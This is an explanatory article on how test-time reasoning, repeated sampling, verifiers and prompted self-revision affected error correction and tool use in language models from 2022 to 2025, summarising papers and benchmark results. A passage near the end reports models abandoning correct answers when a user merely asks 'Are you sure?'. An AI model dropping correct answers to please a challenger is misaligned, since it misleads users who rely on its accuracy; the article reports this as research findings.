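# How reasoning at test time improved error correction and tool use in language models, 2022 to 2025

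## What the terms mean and what changed between 2022 and 2025

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. At the start of 2022, people mostly used such a model by typing a question and reading the reply, which usually included no working. By the middle of 2025, the strongest models wrote pages of working before they replied, and as they worked they went back over steps that looked wrong and ran searches and programs.

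The change has three causes: models use more computation on each answer, developers train them differently, and the software around them does more. Published results often don't separate these causes, so a rise in test scores from one year to the next may be partly due to each.

### How a model writes, and why early mistakes persist

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running it picks one (the likeliest, or a weighted random draw), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a question $x$ and a reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

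$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the earlier tokens, and the procedure never deletes one. Later predictions therefore depend on a wrong token just as they depend on the question. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) states that models of this kind "have no mechanism to correct their own errors".

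Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured the effect on two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, before showing any reasoning, and then justified that answer. In one case it answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When asked separately, it answered correctly that 13 does not divide 9677. Across the three question sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

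One limitation of the design is that every question within a set had the same correct answer. A general bias towards "No" could explain the results on prime numbers, where "No" was the wrong answer to the question and the right answer to the follow-up. It can't explain the results on senators and flights, where the models wrongly answered "Yes" to the question and then "No" to the claim on its own. Snowballing was not limited to the models of 2023. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) still finds it, reports that it is faster in bigger models, and attributes it to each new token's dependence on the model's own earlier output.

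### Chain-of-thought prompting

If a model does badly because it answers too soon, an obvious remedy is to have it write out the intermediate steps first, which are called its chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a user supplies, were enough to get a model to do this.

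In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a similar question about tennis balls and its solution. When that solution gave only the final number, the model answered 27. When the solution showed the arithmetic, the model also wrote out its steps for the apples, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, eight such examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), from 17.9% to 56.9% without changing the parameters. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, because small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The examples also did not help on questions that need a single operation, where PaLM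 scored 94.1% either way.

Earlier results were mixed. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that writing out a solution before answering made their models less accurate on competition problems. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer instead. So a small model could benefit from writing out steps on easy enough problems if it was trained to do so. Wei and colleagues then found that a large model needed no such training.

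### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers limits how many sequential operations the model can perform before it produces the next token. When the model writes out an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass can build on it.

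Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve however long the input is. With $T$ written steps, and an internal representation that grows slowly with input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks where each operation needs the result of the last, such as composing a long series of permutations. Shallow networks failed at these tasks when they had to answer directly and succeeded when they wrote the steps.

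The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a model gains very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, which a model that answers immediately cannot do if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. These theorems describe what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, but they don't establish that training would find that setting.

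Generating extra tokens is not enough to improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues prompted the largest LaMDA model to write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and then answer. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it used a chain of thought. When it wrote the reasoning steps after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The dots probably didn't help because they are the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so they carry no result forward to the next pass.

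A model can also get more serial steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which do this by running their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The well-known reasoning systems of these years wrote out their steps instead.

### Compute, training and software

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation used to answer a question after training. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, and so does sampling several answers to the same question. The simplest way to combine the samples is a majority vote, also called self-consistency, which keeps the most common answer. In *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, Wei and Zhou (2022) reported that PaLM scored 58% on GSM8K with one chain of thought and a calculator, and 74% with a majority vote.

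A verifier is any program or model that judges whether an answer or a step is correct. It may compare answers with an answer key, run software tests, or be a second language model. Cobbe and colleagues trained a language model to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. They labeled the training solutions by their final answers alone, so some that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct.

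In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The model needs only this reward, not text to imitate as in ordinary training. The reward can come from people's preferences between replies. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as one that gives 1 if the final number matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. Such a check doesn't require anyone to write out the solution steps, and it doesn't grade the steps the model takes.

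A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024.

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and the loop it runs in. A tool call is text in a fixed format that makes the scaffold run a program, search or instrument and return the result to the model. In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues' model learned to write sums in a special notation, and a calculator supplied the results in place of the model's own next tokens. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Researchers often rate agents by horizon length, which is the length of the longest task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured in steps or in the time a person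 would need. Even small error rates per step greatly reduce horizon length.

### Two meanings of error correction

People use "error correction" for two abilities that need separate tests.

A model can revise a finished answer when a person or a scaffold prompts it to. In Self-Refine, a scaffold from 2023, one model writes an answer, criticizes it and writes another. The blogger loafengr points out in *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training* that the model may miss its own mistake or find fault with a correct answer. Such revision is called intrinsic self-correction when the model has no outside information. A failed test, a search result or a person's comment is external feedback, and an improvement that relies on it is weaker evidence of the model's own judgement.

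The other ability is noticing a mistake while still reasoning, without being asked to look for one. The incorrect line stays in the text, but the model writes a new one to replace it and continues from there. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a limited number of cases. They suggested training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, then an admission of the error, then the right solution.

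Choosing the best of several independent answers is not correction in either sense, because no answer changes. It is easy to mistake for correction because it can raise scores a lot.

### The tests, and how to read their scores

Four sets of questions recur in this literature.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions; the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.
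- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour contest of 15 questions for strong high-school students, so one question is worth almost seven percentage points.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access 34%.

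Most published GPQA scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out, and random guessing would score about 25%. The subset includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so the experts' 65% on the full set is not a fair comparison for a model's Diamond score.

Scores come as pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, or as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

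$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 3 correct samples out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. The programming model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. However, pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, even though a user may not be able to tell which one is. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%.

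### A timeline

Loafengr divides these years into periods of prompting, scaffolds and new training, though the dates of these periods overlap. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes a move from extra computation at test time towards learned reasoning, and from single models to agents.

| Date | Event | Main cause of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting | More computation per answer |
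| March 2022 | Google researchers introduce the majority vote over sampled chains of thought | More computation per answer |
| October 2022 | ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls | Software |
| February 2023 | Toolformer learns when to call a tool and what to send it | Training |
| March 2023 | Self-Refine and Reflexion prompt a model to criticize its work and try again | Software and more computation |
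| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | Training and more computation |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases R1 and describes how it trained the model | Training and more computation |
| February 2025 | OpenAI releases deep research, an agent that browses the web and runs Python | Training, software and more computation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, which calls tools in the middle of its chain of thought | Training, software and more computation |

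By late 2026, the best models scored close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, which had been the hardest of the four tests in 2023. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI, which publishes its own *GPQA Diamond* page, no longer runs the test on new models.

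## Sampling many answers and choosing one

The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to run the model on it several times. The model samples tokens at random, so the runs differ, and one may avoid a mistake that another made. A selection method then has to choose which answer to submit. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call this approach parallel scaling, as opposed to sequential scaling, where each attempt builds on the one before.

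### Majority vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the majority vote over chains of thought. They prompted a model with worked examples, sampled $m$ solutions to the same question, discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The submitted answer is the most frequent one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

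The term inside the sum is 1 when sample $i$ gave the answer $a$, and 0 otherwise.

In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When PaLM chose the most likely token at each step, it calculated 60 − 20 = 40 and left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Choosing the most common answer relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect solutions tend to reach different ones.

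Sampling 40 answers per question and choosing one raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Neither model was trained further, so the gains came entirely from extra computation. Five or ten samples were usually enough to get most of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability. Agreement among samples was more informative, with higher accuracy on questions where more samples agreed, so a split vote can be a sign that the answer is wrong.

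As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3. A large vote will almost certainly be right if no wrong answer has more than 0.1, but almost certainly wrong if one wrong answer has 0.4, and in that case extra samples make the error more likely. The vote also needs answers that match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, whereas two correct programs or proofs are rarely identical.

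### Best-of-N with a trained verifier

A verifier can judge a solution by its working as well as its final answer, which is all a vote uses. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator model on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. They then trained a verifier on 100 of the generator's attempts at each training problem. For a new question, the generator writes 100 solutions and the scaffold submits the one the verifier rates highest, a method called best-of-N selection (here, N = 100).

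The generator had to produce varied guesses. Cobbe and colleagues stopped training it after two passes through the data, because further training raised its accuracy with a single guess but lowered the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right.

A 6-billion-parameter generator that sampled 100 answers and used a verifier of the same size to choose one slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had the same training on solutions but answered once. That is roughly the benefit of making the model 30 times larger, though it combines the effects of the extra samples and the verifier's training.

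Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per question and then fell. A bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates very highly, and taking the top score selects that solution. Choosing the most common answer among several top-rated solutions helped. The best number to include was three to five out of 100 samples, and about 30 out of 3,200. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and they suspected that the verifier was using rough cues instead of checking the argument.

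### Process reward models

Cobbe and colleagues had labeled solutions by their final answers, which doesn't show where a wrong solution goes wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore had people label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, in solutions to MATH problems written by a version of GPT-4. For most of the data, the labelers stopped at the first mistake. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, since those were the most useful for training it. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

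Researchers call a verifier trained on such labels a process reward model, and one trained on final answers an outcome reward model. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product over its $n$ steps:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(\text{step } j \text{ is correct})$$

Multiplying the scores of ten steps at 0.98 each gives a solution a score of 0.82. If one step drops to 0.1, the solution's score falls to 0.08, so a single doubtful step is enough to rule out a solution. Multiplying also puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage.

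Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems held out from training. Its lead over the outcome model and the majority vote widened as the number of samples grew. On 234 questions from recent high-school science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. On the calculus questions, however, the outcome model scored only 68.9%, compared with 80.0% for the vote.

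The two verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison alone can't show that step labels caused the difference in performance. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and the models trained with step labels did better at every training set size. They took the labels from their large process reward model because labels from people would have cost too much.

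"Let's Verify Step by Step" includes examples of its process reward model succeeding and failing. In one trigonometry problem, the generator succeeded in only about one in a thousand attempts, but the reward model still ranked a correct solution first. In another problem, it missed a counting error. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favorable outcomes out of 30, one per color. But Bob has two balls of the color Alice sent him and can return either one, so there are ten favorable outcomes and the probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

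### Coverage, and why samples share mistakes

No verifier can pick a correct answer that isn't there. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ samples are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $k = 10$, this chance is $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$, so a model that is right 30% of the time would almost always produce the right answer at least once in ten attempts. The average of this chance over a set of problems is called coverage, or pass@k.

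The formula overstates coverage when $p$ is a model's average accuracy on a test. Samples for any one question are independent, but they all come from the same model and share its gaps in knowledge and habitual mistakes, and $p$ varies from question to question. A failed first attempt therefore suggests that the question is hard for this model and that the next attempt will probably fail too. If $p$ is 0.6 for half the questions on a test and zero for the rest, the average is 0.3. With ten samples, the formula gives 97% coverage, but the actual coverage is only about 50%.

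The gap between predicted and actual coverage can be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), Gemma-2B, a small Google model, made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems. It solved 0.02% with one attempt, so the formula predicts coverage of about 86%, but actual coverage was 7.1%.

When the submission has to be one of the samples, accuracy is a product of two probabilities:

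$$P(\text{submission correct}) = P(\text{some sample correct}) \times P(\text{correct one chosen} \mid \text{some sample correct})$$

Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it may lower the chance of choosing a correct one when there is one, because the correct samples it adds are often far outnumbered by wrong ones.

### Repeated sampling and compute allocation in 2024

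Brown and colleagues measured both factors for models of 2024, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On many tasks, the logarithm of coverage $c$ roughly followed a power law in the number of samples:

$$\log c \approx a k^b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly on a set of formal proofs.

The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys: Scaling Inference Compute with Repeated Sampling" (2024) is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, each with tests that a fix must pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. In the same scaffold, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80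 in total, while a single attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These are pass@k scores, which assume that the tests are available to identify a correct fix. Even the benchmark's own tests gave inconsistent results for 11.3% of the issues when run repeatedly on the same fix.

On mathematics, where no test suite was available, the extra samples barely improved accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of 128 MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, an off-the-shelf reward model and a combination of the two. The largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. By the product above, that method's chance of picking a correct answer when one was present fell from about 49% to 42%. A majority vote won't select a correct answer that appears only a few times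 in 10,000 samples, and this reward model didn't pick it out either.

Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the official answers to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in 96 of them. Most of these answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had valid solutions to select.

The methods described so far give every question the same number of samples. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adapted the amount and use of computation to each question. It studied two ways to use the computation, searching with a process reward model and having the model revise its answers, and found that the best choice depended on the question's difficulty. Choosing by difficulty was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. With equal computation, a small model using this strategy could outperform a model 14 times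 larger, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. As with the formula, more attempts achieve little when $p$ is close to zero.

Efficiency also depends on whether one measures tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared voting with longer reasoning in one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy on MATH problems, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because separate samples can run at the same time.

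### Voting and re-ranking with o1

Sampling still helped after developers began training models to reason at length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on the 15-question 2024 AIME with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. A majority vote over 64 samples raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Most of o1's lead over GPT-4o therefore came from its training and the longer reasoning that training produced, and sampling added a smaller amount.

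Voting barely changed o1's score on GPQA Diamond, which was 77.3% with one sample and 78.0% with 64. On the biology questions, voting lowered the score slightly. One possible reason is that o1's samples often agreed on the same wrong option there, for instance because it lacked a fact.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with further training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students. The model had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. The system generated many candidates and chose 50 using their results on the contest's public tests and on tests the model had written, along with a learned scoring function. It earned 213 points, while submitting 50 candidates at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, above the threshold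 for a gold medal. The model could therefore write much better programs than the ones selected under contest conditions, but the system could not reliably identify them.

### Selection with every call charged: SELF-POT

Most of these comparisons ignore the computation used to choose an answer, although judging candidates with a model can take as much computation as another attempt. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted every model call, including those for judging and criticism. Their benchmark, SELF-POT (October 2026), has 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 jobs in a command-line terminal. They tested five cheaper reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. For comparison, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5,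 answered each task once.

On mathematics and programming problems, each cheaper model used up to four methods: answering once, writing two answers and letting a fixed rule choose between them, writing three answers and judging them itself, and criticizing and revising its own answer. For programming, the fixed rule ran each program on the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs that come with the problem, and kept the one that got the most right. Hidden tests then graded the submission.

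Yang and colleagues applied different selection rules to the same three programs that each model had written for each problem, so any difference in results is due to selection. With five models and 100 problems, the maximum score is 500.

| Selection rule | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (one answer, from a separate run) | 419 |
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge, or the first nonempty program if the judge gives no usable choice | 437 |
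| Public examples | 453 |
| Perfect choice among the recorded programs | 457 |

Having a judge choose among sampled programs did worse than answering once, mostly because judge calls failed. In 81 cases, a correct program existed but the system didn't submit it. The judge chose badly in only 17 of these. In the other 64, the run ended without a valid choice, and the original software submitted nothing. Submitting the first nonempty program instead recovered 61 correct answers without more model calls, and turned a loss of 8.6 percentage points against a single answer into a gain of 3.6. Reporting only the original score would have made a fault in the scaffold look like a failure of test-time compute.

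The public examples were also better than the judge at separating correct programs from incorrect ones. In the 98 cases where the three candidates included both, the public examples led to a correct submission 94 times. The judge with the repaired software did so 78 times, although it had access to the same examples. Leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. The third program contributed little, because choosing between the first two by the same rule already gave 448 correct submissions.

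Mathematics problems don't come with examples that can be run to check an answer. Across 292 sets of three answers, the judge with the repaired software submitted 186 correct answers and a majority vote submitted 182. That difference is too small to show which is better, and the vote cost 12% to 21% less. At least one answer was correct in 209 of the sets, so each method missed an available correct answer in more than 20 sets. Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer for 38 problems, but its judge chose correctly for only 30, while the model solved 31 by answering once.

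Self-revision gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested it on only two models, because the others couldn't fit a full answer and a full critique in their context windows. In mathematics, DeepSeek Flash went from 46 correct answers to 48. One gain came from correcting a wrong answer, and the other came on a problem where the first attempt had run out of tokens before giving an answer. Qwen3-Next turned one right answer into a wrong one. In programming, Flash lost one correct program because its critique used up its token allowance and the software submitted nothing, while Qwen3-Next's score didn't change. On the app workflows, where Flash reviewed its progress after every two steps, it completed 55 tasks instead of 78. On the terminal jobs, it completed none instead of three.

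Comparing plans did not help the agents on average either. Because an agent's actions change its surroundings, the models drafted several plans, chose one and carried out only that one. This lowered the average success rate on the workflows by more than four points. For two of the models, the result is almost no evidence about planning, because they often failed to complete the planning steps in the required format. With two plans to choose from, GPT-OSS failed in this way in 117 of 160 workflows and MiniMax in 159.

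Sampling a low-priced model several times sometimes cost more than using a higher-priced one. Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems at about 10 cents each, while Flash with three answers and a judge solved 52 at nearly 18 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the peak price, Flash would have cost less than Opus. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with a single answer, at about a cent each, and none of the other four models beat that with repeated sampling. Each model attempted each task only once per method, so differences of one or two tasks could be due to chance.

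### When sampling corrects errors

Sampling corrects an error when the right answer appears among the samples and the selection method picks it. Sometimes the right answer never appears. Brown and colleagues ran eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on the programming-contest problems, and none of them solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. When the right answer does appear, voting is enough to select it if the mistakes vary from sample to sample. A mistake that the model makes most of the time will win the vote, so correcting it takes a verifier that doesn't make the same mistake. Running the program is a more dependable check than having the same model judge it. Both methods also assume that a failed attempt has no effect beyond using computation. An agent that has already changed someone's files or messages can't just discard the attempt and try again.

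## Prompting a model to revise its own answer

A scaffold can show the model its first answer and prompt it for a better one, instead of sampling new answers and choosing among them. This should work if recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. In 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion reported large gains from this approach without any training. Later that year, other researchers found that on reasoning problems the gains mostly disappeared when the scaffold had no access to the correct answers.

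### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model in three roles, each with its own prompt. The model writes an answer $y_0$ to a question $x$, then writes feedback $f_0$ on that answer, then rewrites the answer using the feedback. The scaffold repeats the last two steps up to four times and keeps every earlier draft in the prompt, so each new draft depends on all of them:

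$$y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

The prompts contained examples of feedback that named a specific fault and proposed a change. In one case, the model had written a loop to add the numbers from 1 to $n$. It criticized the loop as slow, suggested the formula $n(n+1)/2$, and used it in its next draft.

Self-Refine improved results on six of seven tasks. With it, GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of a set of programs, compared with 27.3% in one pass. In a conversation test, GPT-4's revised replies were preferred to its first replies 74.6% of the time. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

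Madaan and colleagues traced the poor result in mathematics to the feedback. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of the solutions, although about a quarter of its answers were incorrect. When the scaffold used the answer key to send only wrong answers back for revision, GPT-3.5 reached 68.9%. The researchers also read 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematics solutions. The feedback misplaced the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The other 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

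### Reflexion

Reflexion, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), restarts the task after a failure instead of editing the old answer. The model reads the record of its failed attempt and writes a short note about what went wrong. The scaffold puts this note in the prompt for the next attempt and usually keeps the last one to three notes. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning, because the notes change the model's behavior while its parameters stay the same.

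One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to use a lamp there. It wrote in its note that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

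With such notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted without them. On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex, Reflexion with GPT-4 scored 91.0%, while GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%. But on a second set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%, and on a simulated shopping site the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts.

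The scaffold must also detect when an attempt has failed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the answer key and let the agent retry only the questions it got wrong. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and the scaffold ran them.

An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of the tests and the notes separately. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and notes. Tests without notes left the score at 60%. Notes without tests lowered it to 52%, because the model couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the drop is an early example of revision making answers worse when the model has to judge its own work.

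### Results without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much such results depend on the answer key. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again. In one condition, the scaffold checked each answer against the key and stopped once the model got it right. In the other, the model went through two rounds and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests included CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

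| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the key deciding when to stop | Revised twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

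When an answer key determines which answers the model revises, its score can't fall, because correct answers are kept and wrong ones get another try. On multiple-choice questions, even switching wrong answers to other options at random would raise the score. Anyone using this method also already has the correct answers, so they don't need the model's.

Without the answer key, every score fell. Some of the drops were small. GPT-3.5 got about 16 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K questions right. GPT-4 was tested on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions and got 13 fewer right, a drop of 6.5 points. The drop on CommonSenseQA is much too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards picking a different one.

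When prompted to review its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than the reverse. In one problem, a party has 16 invited guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag. The model first removed the quarter of guests who wouldn't come and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. On review, it identified the double counting and corrected the total to $24. Another problem was to find how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and they are sold at four for $5. The model correctly answered $75, but when asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a calculation mistake that didn't exist and changed the answer to a wrong one.

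The instruction in these examples was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral instructions on two other models, but none raised accuracy. With the mildest wording, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200, while Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds. So careful wording removed most of the harm for the stronger model.

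Even a brief challenge that offers no evidence can make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on their answers to seven classification tasks. After "Are you sure?", the models changed 27% of their answers and average accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. When the challenge began with "I don't think so", they changed 57% and accuracy fell by 23 points.

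### Weak first prompts and unequal numbers of answers

Huang and colleagues also questioned some of the gains that didn't depend on an answer key. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, while the feedback prompt included an instruction to find the missing ones. Revision could therefore have helped simply because the feedback prompt made this requirement clear.

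Using Madaan and colleagues' prompts, Huang and colleagues found that revision raised the share of required concepts that the model included from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the concepts. With that instruction, the model included 81.8% in a single call, and revising those answers lowered the share to 75.1%. The missing instruction explains the gain on this task, one of seven, but the gains on other tasks, such as program speed, may have had other causes.

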